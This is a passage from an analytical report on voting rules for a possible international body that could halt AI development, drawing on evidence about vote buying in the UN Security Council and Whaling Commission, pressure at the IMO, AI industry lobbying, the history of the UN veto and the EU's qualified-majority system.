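The scheme works only if the members believe the buyer's promises, the buyer can observe their votes, there is no rival buyer, and the members care only about the outcome and the money. Dal Bó shows that the cost rises if any of these conditions fails. A developer who could only pay a flat price per vote would have to compensate two of the three neighbours in full. Governments answer to voters and allies for how they vote, so a buyer is unlikely to capture a treaty body for nothing. But the model explains how influence can cost much less than the damage it causes. Dal Bó cites American data in which some interest groups received political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they had spent, although their spending may not have caused all of those benefits.

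### Aid to Security Council members

The UN Security Council's ten elected members serve for two years and can't immediately stand again. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) used this rotation to look for vote buying. It compared the aid each developing country received while on the Council with what it received in other years, using 5,425 country-years from 1946 to 2001. On average, American aid rose by 59% when a country joined.

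Kuziemko and Werker tested whether Council members receive more aid because serving draws attention to them, or because their standing was already rising when they won the seat. They ranked the years by how many New York Times articles mentioned the Council. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the quietest third of years and nearly 170% more in the busiest third. Countries plan their campaigns for a seat years ahead, so they could hardly have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis. Aid also rose in the year a country was elected to the Council and returned to roughly its old level after the term ended, which is hard to explain by a lasting change in the country's reputation.

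International lenders seem to have favoured members too. In *Global Horse Trading* (2008), Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland studied 197 countries between 1951 and 2004 and found that elected members were more likely to be in an IMF programme. They also found some evidence that the IMF set these members fewer conditions. In *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009), they studied 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that elected members got more World Bank projects but not larger loans.

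None of these studies looked at how members voted. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) did, using a record of 2,530 Council decisions from 1946 to 2015, including failed ones. American aid rose by about 42% for elected members that voted with the United States every time that year, but not for those that disagreed even once. IMF and World Bank loans each rose by about 51% for loyal members, although for the World Bank the difference between loyal and disloyal members was not statistically significant.

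Dreher and colleagues also found that the United States tended to reward its allies directly, while less friendly countries got their money through the IMF and World Bank. They think this is because American voters might object to aid for an unfriendly government but have trouble tracing a multilateral loan back to their own government. Members of a body that halts AI could also be rewarded through a third institution, and even a diligent journalist might not connect the reward to the vote.

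It is a little surprising that anyone bought elected members' votes. Kuziemko and Werker cite a standard index of voting power, based on how often a member's vote would decide the outcome, that gives each permanent member 19.6% of the power in the Council and each elected member less than 0.2%. The United States may have wanted unanimous support, which makes military action more popular at home. A veto should be worth much more to a buyer than an elected member's vote. In November 1990 China abstained when it could have vetoed the use of force against Iraq. Dreher and colleagues quote a congressman who said that the US administration released a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately afterwards.

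Threats work alongside rewards. Yemen voted against the same resolution, and the United States cut its aid.

The evidence that votes affected aid is strong, but most of it comes from countries that needed the money. Nobody is likely to buy the United States' or China's vote with aid, so the results apply more to the smaller states that would hold vetoes under a unanimity rule.

### Japanese aid and whaling votes

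The International Whaling Commission gives every member one public vote and no veto. Members vote on little except whaling, and aid donors have been split on it for decades, with Japan in favour of commercial whaling and the United States, Britain and France against. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, used this split to compare how rival donors reacted to the same votes. He sorted aid recipients by how often they voted with Japan between 1991 and 2006, and tracked their aid from all four donors.

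After a country joined the pro-whaling bloc, Japanese aid to it rose by about $9 per head in the first year and another $9 in the second, then stayed at that level. These results depend heavily on a few Caribbean islands. For a country of 100,000 people, $18 per head is $1.8 million a year, a very small amount for Japan.

Aid from the three anti-whaling donors fell by about $19 per person, but it had started falling before the countries changed sides. Some governments may therefore have turned to Japan because they were already losing aid elsewhere. Japan's own aid changed only after a country had joined, which is better evidence of a reward.

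Earlier research was weaker. *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (Miller and Dolsak, 2007) and a later study by Jonathan Strand and John Tuman considered only Japan's aid, so they could not compare it with other donors' aid. When Dippel repeated both analyses, neither set of results survived standard statistical checks.

Japan denied buying votes. In a statement published by Scoop, *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002), its alternate commissioner, Masayuki Komatsu, pointed out that anti-whaling India received 187 times as much Japanese aid as pro-whaling St Vincent and the Grenadines. But India had nearly 10,000 times as many people, so St Vincent received roughly fifty times as much per head. *What Drives Japanese Whaling Policy?* (Butler-Stroud, 2016) reports that Japan announced in 1999 that it would use aid to shift the votes. Butler-Stroud works for a whale conservation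 group, so he is not a neutral source.

By 2005 the pro-whaling bloc included 25 aid recipients, some of them landlocked. A year later Japan's side won a simple majority for a declaration supporting its position, but it never came close to ending the ban on commercial whaling. Ending the ban takes three-quarters of the votes according to ENN's *Japanese Aid to Smaller Nations Coincides with Whaling Votes* and two-thirds according to Dippel. This high threshold protected the ban against a buyer that wanted to lift it, but by then Japan's bloc was also large enough to block new whale sanctuaries.

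### A shipping vote under pressure

In the whaling case a majority was expensive to buy. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is a counterexample, because there a government used threats instead of money. In April 2025 the IMO's members voted 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions, to approve a draft Net-Zero Framework, which combined a fuel standard for ships with a charge on their emissions. Formal adoption in October would have required support from two-thirds of the treaty members that voted.

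A week before the October vote, the US government threatened countries that supported the framework. It listed port fees, visa restrictions for crews, commercial penalties and sanctions on officials. At the meeting, Saudi Arabia proposed a one-year adjournment, which needed only a simple majority. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

In April, 80% of those voting backed the framework, but six months later only 46% opposed the delay. American threats probably explain part of the change, but not necessarily all of it. Some governments had doubts of their own, and voting for a delay is easier than voting against the policy itself.

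The delay then turned into a renegotiation. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework still looked largely intact in September 2026, despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it. In November a working group ended without an agreed text. Most states that spoke there still supported the original design, according to a summary by University College London researchers in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026).

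The members were due to consider adoption again on 4 December, but the IMO gave that day to its regular committee meeting. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported on the meeting's opening morning that there would be no vote. The committee agreed an outline for a new legal text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) described as weaker than the earlier agreement. The rules would now enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blamed a handful of countries for holding up a design that most members supported.

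The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. He argued that forcing a result at the expense of unity could make it harder to write guidelines and set up verification later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This concern is reasonable, since shipping rules depend on governments enforcing them in their ports. But avoiding a vote meant that an organisation with a majority rule sought something close to consensus, which gave the objectors more power than their votes did.

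Supporters of an AI halt could lose in the same way. Even if a halt required two-thirds of the votes, opponents might need only a simple majority to postpone the decision. A company in the middle of a training run could benefit as much from a year's delay as from a rejection. Drafters could require the same majority for an adjournment as for the decision, or limit adjournments to a few days.

### Governments that host AI companies

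If a country's economy depends on AI, AI companies would not have to bribe its government to influence how it uses its veto. The companies supply government agencies, pay taxes and employ voters, and officials may honestly believe that what is good for the companies is good for the country. Outsiders can't easily tell a government that has weighed these interests from one whose vote a company controls.

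In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models. Two AI companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had argued against the rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. The rules survived in a weaker form, so the companies' home governments had influence but not a veto.

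Industry pressure grew in 2025. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause parts of its AI Act for two years. In November, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. In the United States, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation.

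The companies did not always win. Much of the industry wanted a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the US House passed one, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court instead. In June 2026 his government shut off Anthropic's newest models over the company's objections. These cases suggest that AI companies have a good deal of influence over their host governments but do not control them. The effect of lobbying is also hard to separate from that of other motives, such as competition with China.

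A halt is more likely to be blocked if some veto holders host leading AI companies. Suppose two of the fifteen members are host states that always oppose a halt, and each of the others has an independent 5% chance of capture. If a halt needs ten votes, capturing four more members is enough to block it. The chance of that is about 0.3%, roughly sixty times higher than if all fifteen members had a 5% chance of capture.

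Companies could also influence governments elsewhere. In May 2025 OpenAI began offering to help countries build data centres. There is no evidence that it tied these offers to a vote, but a large data centre could matter far more to a small country than the aid Japan gave for whaling votes. A government that had built one would also lose money if a pause left the data centre idle.

### Possible defences

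Recusal is the most direct defence. The treaty could exclude members from decisions in which they have a direct stake, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections. This would suit applications for exceptional training runs, where a government could stand aside if one of its companies had applied. It would not work for a general halt, because the United States and China would have the largest stakes and neither would obey a halt it had no say in. Recusal would also leave fewer members to buy.

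Whether votes should be public is less clear, because publication lets citizens punish a government that sells its vote but also lets the buyer check that the government voted as agreed. In Dal Bó's three-member model, secret votes cost the buyer more than public ones, unless being seen to vote the wrong way hurts a member more than twice as much as the bad decision itself. Above that level, public votes are no cheaper to buy than secret ones, and citizens can replace the members who sold theirs.

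Japan, which has been accused of buying votes at the Whaling Commission, proposed secret ballots at every meeting from 2001 to 2006. Secrecy would have made it harder to check how any bought votes were cast, but Dippel suggests it would also have protected governments that supported whaling from their own citizens. A poll commissioned by the World Wildlife Fund found little public support for whaling in most of the pro-whaling countries.

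Public votes are probably the better choice for an AI body, because halting or resuming development would attract far more attention than whaling does. But they would deter bribes from a company better than pressure from a great power. Dal Bó warns that publishing votes can backfire if the buyer pays the citizens whom the voting officials represent. A foreign government can do this with aid or trade, and citizens may then forgive a bad vote that brought their country a new port.

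A double majority requires a decision to pass two counts. It might need, for example, the votes of ten of fifteen members that together hold two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A buyer could not end a halt just by winning the votes of small, poor states, but it could block a decision by defeating whichever count was cheaper. The United States has well over a third of the computing power, so the rule in this example would give it a veto. Double majorities are therefore more useful for protecting a halt than for starting one.

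Dal Bó proposes another safeguard against buyers who want to pass a measure. Before the main vote, members hold a secret ballot on whether to require unanimity, and the change takes effect if at least *M* of them want it. To win, the buyer must fully compensate *N* − *M* + 1 of the *N* members for rejecting the change. Suppose lifting a halt takes ten votes in fifteen, but any five members can switch the decision to unanimity. The buyer would then have to fully compensate eleven members instead of paying almost nothing. However, five honest but stubborn members could use the same procedure to keep a needless halt in place.

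The Security Council studies give little support to rotating seats as a defence, even though a buyer has to start again with each new group. American aid rose in the year a country won election to the Council, before it had cast a vote, so two years was plenty of time to make a deal. Drawing members by lot shortly before each decision would give a buyer less time, but it would also give governments less time to study the evidence. That might be acceptable for exceptional training runs, where a technical committee could prepare the evidence in advance. For a general halt, letting every member vote under a qualified majority would probably protect the body better, since a buyer would have to win over more governments.

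## Why do great powers get vetoes, and what has that cost the UN Security Council?

In 1945 the great powers insisted on having vetoes in the UN Security Council. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy, with punishment for any country that broke its rules. Bernard Baruch presented the proposal, which became known as the Baruch Plan, to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, no great power could have used its veto to escape punishment for building a bomb.

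### The Baruch Plan

The authority would have owned or managed every uranium mine and every plant able to make bomb material, and would have licensed and inspected safer uses. Once these controls were working, the United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

Most of this came from an earlier report by a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The report left out punishment. The committee expected that a country preparing to build bombs would have to seize the authority's plants, which would warn the others in time to respond. Baruch thought a treaty without certain punishment was worthless, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any punishment in the Security Council. American officials also knew that their monopoly on the bomb would not last. They lost little by giving up the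 veto on this one subject, since they could expect a friendly majority.

The Soviet Union could expect the opposite, since it and Poland held two of the Commission's twelve seats. Inspectors would have entered Soviet territory early, while the United States kept its bombs until a late stage. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons within three months. He also refused any change to the veto.

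At the end of December the Commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority had no way to make Moscow take part. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution endorsing the plan, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

Historians disagree about how much the veto mattered. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the punishment clauses added nothing to the treaty and were almost certain to make the Soviet Union refuse it. If a great power broke the rules, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the treaty said about voting. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks Stalin was determined to have a bomb and would have refused the milder version too. Barton Bernstein argued that neither government would accept the risks the other wanted it to take. Some historians doubt that the United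 States was sincere, since it tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks.

Holloway's view fits the timing best, because Stalin had made the bomb a top priority in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The veto was probably one obstacle among several. In December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that no veto should apply to the inspectors' daily work, though he wanted to keep it for decisions on punishment. A great power may give up its veto over some of a body's decisions but not others.

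### Why outvoting a great power achieves little

The UN's founders had already made Acheson's argument in a more general form. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) says they wanted to avoid two failures of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Any member of the League's Council could block action, and the United States had never joined. The founders limited the veto to five states to solve the first problem, and offered it to the strongest states to solve the second. The great powers also pointed out that their own forces would have to carry out any military action the Council ordered.

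Smaller states objected that the veto violated their equality and would lock in the balance of power of 1945, but they had little leverage. At the founding conference in San Francisco, US Senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter, the UN's founding treaty. He then tore up his copy of the draft.

The Korean War shows what can happen when the Council acts without a great power's consent. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because China's seat still belonged to the government in Taiwan. The Council recommended that members help defend the South, and no Soviet delegate was there to veto it. By the end of the year, an American-led force under the UN flag was fighting the Chinese army. A Soviet veto would have kept the force from fighting under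 that flag, although the United States would probably have fought anyway.

*Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli, 2006) models an organization whose members vote repeatedly on whether to take a joint action. Nobody can force them to carry out a decision, so an outvoted member complies only if it would lose more from the collapse of future cooperation than it would gain by refusing now.

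The member complies with an unwelcome decision if its loss from complying, *c*, is no more than *b* × *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*). Here *b* is the average yearly benefit of keeping the voting system going, and *δ* is the weight a government gives to next year compared with this one. If *b* is 1 and *δ* is 0.9, the member will accept a loss of up to 9. If *δ* falls to 0.8, it will accept a loss of only up to 4.

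In the basic model, the best rule that members will obey is either the majority rule they would choose if they could enforce it perfectly, or unanimity. Unanimity works because it never requires members to act against their interests. Raising the threshold only part of the way doesn't help, because a member outvoted under a two-thirds rule has just as much reason to refuse as one outvoted under a simple majority. If the two-thirds rule produces worse decisions overall, the member also has less future benefit to lose by refusing.

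The model predicts unanimity where the stakes are high or governments care little about the future, and both conditions could apply to an AI halt. A government that expects the race for advanced AI to end within three years would give little weight to good relations after that. But the basic model assumes that members are alike, that joint action needs all of them, and that the only punishment is the loss of cooperation. Under those assumptions every member gets a veto or none does, so the model can't explain why the UN gave vetoes to only five. The natural explanation is that strong states can pressure weak ones into complying, but nobody can pressure the strong ones. Drafters could also make compliance more likely under majority voting by giving members something valuable that they would lose by defecting, such as access to chips.

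### When a state can act without the Council

A veto also gives its holder less power if another state can ignore it. Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) models a superpower that would prefer the Council's approval but has the outside option of acting alone or with allies if the Council does not agree. The other veto holders in the model want a weaker response.

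Suppose the members are choosing how strongly to respond to a crisis, on a scale from 0 to 10, and have so far done nothing. One veto holder prefers a response of 2, and the superpower prefers 9. If the superpower can act only through the Council, the reluctant member will reject any response of 4 or more. Now suppose the superpower could carry out its preferred response alone, but would consider the drawbacks of acting alone as bad as a response three points away from the one it prefers. It would then reject any Council decision below 6 and act by itself. The reluctant member would rather have 6, or even 8, than 9, so it allows a resolution it would otherwise have vetoed.

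Voeten's main result is that a credible threat to act alone lets the superpower get much more from the Council than its formal veto would suggest. The result assumes that the other members believe the threat. If they doubt it, they may demand too much, in which case the superpower acts alone and they get nothing. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's authorisation, because NATO's members expected Russia and possibly China to veto it.

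For AI, the outside options would probably favour states that want to continue development. A state that wants a halt can restrict its own companies and withhold chips from others, but it cannot easily stop a rival from ignoring the halt and continuing to train models. Voeten's logic would then work in reverse, and supporters of a halt would have to settle for terms that a reluctant great power preferred to continuing alone.

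### How Article 27 works

Article 27 of the UN Charter establishes both the Council's nine-vote threshold and its vetoes. Except on procedural questions, a decision needs "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The Council has long allowed decisions to pass when a permanent member abstains, although the text, read literally, would require all five to vote yes. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971.

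Permanent members can express mild disapproval by abstaining, as voters can with an ordinary no vote in the scheme that Bouton and colleagues tested. In November 2025, China and Russia had serious misgivings about an American plan for Gaza but abstained and let it pass. According to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, only 61.4% of them with the support of all fifteen members. The other 17 would have failed as written if every resolution had needed fifteen votes.

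Article 27 also requires a member that is a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on settling it peacefully, though not from decisions on sanctions or force. Members obeyed this rule eight times between 1946 and 1951, and one scholar counted sixteen violations between 1952 and 1990. Since 1960 members have hardly ever abstained under it. Russia has vetoed draft resolutions about its own war in Ukraine.

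Security Council Report suggests that in 2014 the other permanent members may have kept quiet about Russia's violation of the UN Charter's recusal rule to protect their own right to vote. The Charter also does not define "dispute" or "party to a dispute". A recusal rule in a pause agreement would need to define both terms, and someone other than the veto holders would have to apply it.

### Who has vetoed what

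*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) gives these totals up to 7 April 2026. The subjects come mainly from Security Council Report.

| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Since 1990 | Frequent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 156 | 42 | New UN members, Syria, Ukraine |
| United States | 94 | 27 | Israel and the Palestinians, southern Africa |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | Southern Rhodesia, South Africa |
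| China | 22 | 19 | Syria, jointly with Russia |
| France | 18 | 0 | South Africa, Namibia |

Later votes in 2026 bring Russia's total to at least 158 vetoes and China's to at least 23. The table leaves out two vetoes from private meetings because the official records do not identify who cast them.

The members that expected to be outvoted used the veto most. In the UN's first two decades, the West had a comfortable majority, and the Soviet Union vetoed often while the United States never did. The Soviet Union used 51 vetoes to keep out new UN members, mostly countries friendly to the West, until a deal in 1955 admitted sixteen countries from both sides. The West lost its majority as former colonies joined the UN. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970 and has since used the veto more than any other member, most often to protect Israel.

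Syria's civil war produced the longest recent deadlock. Russia has vetoed eighteen drafts on Syria since 2011, and China joined it on ten. By August 2015 the war had killed more than 250,000 people. No one can know how many of them a resolution could have saved, since the Council would still have needed someone to enforce it.

In 2024 the permanent members vetoed seven drafts, the most since 1986. In 2025 they cast four vetoes, two by Russia against amendments to a resolution on Ukraine and two by the United States against calls for a ceasefire in Gaza. All ten elected members had sponsored the Gaza draft that the United States vetoed in June, and it got 14 votes in favour (UN Geneva, *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza*, 2025).

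Permanent members have blocked at least three draft resolutions in 2026. In April, Russia and China vetoed one on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, although eleven members supported it, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026). In September they vetoed the expert panel on Iran sanctions, and on 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara.

### A mission that neither side meant to end so soon

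The Western Sahara vote ended a peacekeeping mission that the US and Russia had both proposed to keep for at least another six months. The UN sent the mission in 1991 to monitor a ceasefire between Morocco, which claims the territory, and the independence movement Polisario. Its mandate ran out on 31 October 2026. Lederer (2026) reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the American draft would have kept the mission until April 2027, replaced it with a political one and backed Moroccan sovereignty. The Russian draft would have extended the existing mandate for a year.

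Russia vetoed the first draft. The second failed with three votes in favor, one against and eleven abstentions, so the United States did not need its veto. The mandate then expired. Gaston warns in *Beyond the Veto* that the UN is losing its ability to monitor the ceasefire line and calm incidents there while the dispute remains unresolved.

Veto player theory does not easily explain this result. If Russia and the United States both preferred a short extension to immediate closure, the winset was not empty, and the theory predicts that they would have reached a deal. Perhaps each expected the other to give in, or Russia cared more about the wording on sovereignty than about the mission. An AI halt with an expiry date could end the same way, with every member in favour of some extension but no majority for any particular text.

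The Council has sometimes recovered from such a failure. In July 2020 and July 2022 Russia vetoed drafts on bringing aid into Syria without the government's consent, and within days the Council adopted a version that Russia could accept. When Russia vetoed a third renewal in July 2023, no compromise followed. Russia says its vetoes force members to negotiate, which is sometimes true, but the tactic is dangerous if the measure lapses before they finish.

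### Drafts that never reach a vote

Veto counts leave out proposals that members drop or weaken because they expect a veto. Diplomats call this a "pocket veto". Security Council Report says the threat of a veto prevented serious action against atrocities in places including Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan. In 2025 some members spent months seeking a resolution or formal statement on Myanmar's civil war but got only a press statement, largely because China and Russia resisted.

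Nobody has a reliable count of pocket vetoes. A draft enters the public record only if a member circulates it officially, and members usually wait to do that until it has a good chance of passing. A veto threat hinted at in private leaves no record, and the government that made it may deny it. The number of vetoes cast can also overstate how much the rule prevents, since members sometimes force a vote on a draft they know will fail to embarrass the country that will veto it.

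A permanent member can also undermine a decision after allowing it, by failing to pay its share. In November 2025 the United States owed $2.37 billion for peacekeeping, China $697 million and Russia $193 million. The UN began cutting peacekeeping spending by 15% and sending home a quarter of its uniformed staff. A pause agreement that relied on its richest members to pay for inspectors would let them undermine inspections in the same way, whatever its voting rules.

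### What the Council still agrees on

During the Cold War the Council imposed only two sanctions regimes, on Southern Rhodesia and South Africa. Since then it has imposed many, and some of its strongest measures concern weapons:

- In 1991 Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and admit inspectors.
- In 2004 Resolution 1540 ordered every state to pass laws to keep such weapons away from terrorists and other private groups.
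- In 2013 Resolution 2118 required Syria to destroy its chemical weapons.
- Between 2006 and 2017 a series of resolutions restricted North Korea's arms trade, coal exports and oil imports because of its nuclear and missile tests.

Resolution 1540 is the nearest precedent for a global rule on a dangerous technology. The Council adopted it unanimously, and it binds all UN members, including those that had no vote on it. In November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council unanimously extended the mandate of the committee that oversees it by ten years.

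The Syrian resolution passed while Russia was vetoing other drafts on the same war. The United States had threatened to bomb Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus. One explanation, based on Voeten's model, is that Russia preferred supervised disarmament to American air strikes on its ally. Russia may also have had its own reasons to want the weapons gone, so the threat was probably only part of the cause.

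The five permanent members kept their own nuclear weapons while voting for these measures to deny them to others. An AI body with the same voting rule could probably agree to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and weaker states. But a halt would also have to bind veto holders that have leading AI companies, and the Council has no record of successfully binding its own veto holders.

Even the permanent members' agreement on other countries' weapons has weakened. China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea in May 2022, and nearly two years later a Russian veto ended the expert panel.

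### Did distance matter more than number?

The Council has always had five veto holders, but relations between them have changed enormously. Veto player theory predicts that the Council made fewer decisions when their positions were further apart. The resolution counts below are based on the numbers the Council assigns to its resolutions.

| Period | Vetoes per year | Resolutions per year |
|---|---|---|
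| 1946–1989 | 5.3 | 15 |
| 1990–2021 | 2.0 | 62 |
| 2022–2025 | 6.0 | 49 |

The number of resolutions the Security Council adopts each year quadrupled after the Cold War but has since fallen, from 57 in 2021 to 44 in 2025, the fewest since 1991. The resolution of 30 November 2026 was the 28th of that year, so the Council would need to adopt another 16 in December to match 2025.

The direction of these changes supports the theory, but their size is harder to interpret. Members have cast vetoes slightly more often since 2022 than during the Cold War, yet they have adopted more than three times as many resolutions a year. Many of those resolutions renew missions and sanctions that the Council created when its members got on better, and renewing a mission is a smaller step than starting one. The Council also had more civil wars to deal with after 1990. Fewer resolutions can mean deadlock, but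 they can also mean less disagreement over new subjects and fewer missions left to renew.

Comparing two votes from the same year avoids some of these problems. On 30 November 2026, less than three months after the veto of the Iran panel, the Council unanimously renewed a similar panel on the Somali armed group Al-Shabaab until the end of 2027 (Xinhua, *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee*, 2026). The same five states held vetoes both times, but they disagreed much more about Iran than about Al-Shabaab.

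The number of vetoes never changed, so none of this shows that the number is unimportant. Who has used them is better evidence. France and the United Kingdom cast their last vetoes in December 1989, over the American invasion of Panama. China has cast none alone since 1999. Every draft vetoed since then would still have failed if only Russia and the United States had held vetoes. Tsebelis's absorption rule predicts this for veto holders whose positions lie between or alongside those of others.

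The three less active veto holders may still have affected decisions even when they did not cast a veto. China can threaten to use its veto, and Russia might have backed down more often if it had been isolated. But China does not always side with Russia, and has abstained on several drafts that Russia vetoed, including ones on Syria, Yemen and North Korea.

The number of Council statements, which need the agreement of all fifteen members, fell much further than the number of resolutions, on which members can abstain. Formal presidential statements dropped from an average of 22 a year in 2011–2020 to eight in 2025, and press statements from 88 a year in 2013–2022 to 34. Both fell by over 60%, while resolutions fell by 25% from their 2014–2023 average. Members may simply have stopped trying to negotiate statements, since these matter less than resolutions.

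Appointments have the same weakness, as the WTO found with its judges. In 2025 the Security Council's members did not agree on who would chair its committees until 29 May, then the longest delay on record. In 2026 they still had no agreement after eight months, a new record, mainly because of the dispute over Iran, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026).

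### Attempts to limit the veto

Since April 2022 the UN General Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already discussing the subject in an emergency session. Liechtenstein led the campaign for this rule, and 83 states sponsored it, including the United States, Britain and France. The Assembly had held thirteen such debates by the end of 2025. Permanent members do not have to explain their vetoes there, but all of them have chosen to speak.

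The debates have not reduced the number of vetoes. Before the October 2026 debate on the Iran panel, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that such debates "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action" (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). Vetoes might have been more common without the debates, though no one can measure that. Publicity probably works best on a government that is embarrassed by its position, and Russia and the United States have generally defended their vetoes openly.

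The Assembly can also take up a subject itself. Under a 1950 resolution called "Uniting for Peace", nine Council members can refer a deadlocked crisis to it, and no veto applies because the referral is procedural. The Assembly can only recommend action, but its recommendations have had some effect. After it called for a register of war damage in Ukraine in 2022, the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, set one up. A similar referral from a deadlocked AI body could produce an investigation or a public warning, but not a binding halt.

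Other reformers have asked the permanent members to restrain themselves. Since 2015, 107 states have supported a French and Mexican proposal that the five stop using vetoes in cases of mass atrocity, and 130 have signed a code of conduct promising not to vote against credible action to stop such crimes. France supports both measures and the United Kingdom has signed the code, but neither country has cast a veto for 37 years, so they gave up little. China, Russia and the United States, which still use the veto, have not signed up to either measure.

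The permanent members had considerable influence over the wording of these proposals. An international commission set up by Canada suggested in 2001 that they refrain from vetoes unless their "vital state interests" were involved, which would have exempted the cases they cared about most. The code applies only to "credible" draft resolutions because the United Kingdom insisted on that word. At a UN summit in 2005, China, Russia and the United States reportedly had any mention of restraint removed.

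Changing the Charter is harder still, because Article 108 requires an amendment to win the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. Each of the five can therefore block the removal of its own veto. UN members amended the Charter in 1965 to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen, but did not change the vetoes. Talks on further reform have run since 2009. IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026) reports that in October 2026 India complained of a "disguised, de facto veto" on their progress.

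Small states anticipated this in San Francisco and won a clause, Article 109, that put a conference to review the Charter on the General Assembly's agenda after ten years. The conference never took place, and any change it recommended would still have needed the permanent members' ratification.

Drafters of a pause agreement could avoid this by giving vetoes an expiry date. After that date, a qualified majority would decide unless the members had agreed to renew the vetoes. The great powers might accept an expiry date more readily at the start, when they don't yet know which side of a future vote they will be on. After a veto had protected its AI industry for ten years, a government would know much better what it was giving up.

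## What has the European Union's mix of unanimity and qualified majority shown?

European Union governments decide some subjects unanimously and others by qualified majority, so researchers can compare how the same states behave under both rules. They can't easily do this with the Security Council, where the same five states hold vetoes over nearly every important subject. The European comparison is imperfect, because the governments kept unanimity for the subjects they cared about most, and decisions on those would probably be slow under any rule.

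### Fifteen states and 65% of the population

Each of the 27 member states is represented by a minister, who votes for its government in the Council of the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all laws, and the Council usually adopts them jointly with the elected European Parliament. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, about 80% of EU laws pass by qualified majority. A proposal needs the votes of at least 55% of the states (15 of 27), and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. The population test does not apply if fewer than four states vote against the proposal.

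The EU's qualified majority has two tests, one counting states and the other population, and they protect different states. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the EU's population, but they need a fourth state to block a law. The thirteen smallest states have about a tenth of the population, but they can block a law because it needs fifteen states and only fourteen would remain.

| Procedure | What a decision needs | What happens if a state abstains |
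|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority | 15 of 27 states, with 65% of the population | It counts as a vote against |
| Reinforced majority, for proposals from outside the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief | 20 of 27 states, with 65% of the population | It counts as a vote against |
| Unanimity | No state against | The decision can still pass |
| Unanimity with constructive abstention, in foreign policy | No state against, and not too many formal abstentions | The abstaining state need not apply the decision |

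The Council of the EU's *Voting system* lists the main subjects that still need unanimity, including foreign and security policy, the admission of new members, the EU's long-term budget and the harmonisation of indirect taxes such as VAT. Foreign policy has a few exceptions, such as the appointment of a special representative, but even there a government can stop a majority vote by citing vital national interests.

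Constructive abstentions block a decision only if the abstaining states make up at least a third of the members and at least a third of the population. The Jacques Delors Institute (2026), a think tank, calls this a kind of "super-qualified majority" and suggests it should guide future foreign policy decisions. In 2008 the EU sent a civilian mission to Kosovo although five members did not recognise Kosovo's independence. EPRS (2023), the European Parliament's research service, credits a constructive abstention with getting the mission started, but says the split further strained the mission's resources. A halt on AI development could not work this way if the abstaining state had a leading AI company, because that state would be free to continue development.

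### Counting the coalitions that could win

In *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs* (2005), Tsebelis compared the thresholds that EU governments considered as the union grew from 15 members to 25. If each state votes yes or no, 25 states can vote in about 33.5 million combinations, and Tsebelis counted how many would pass a law.

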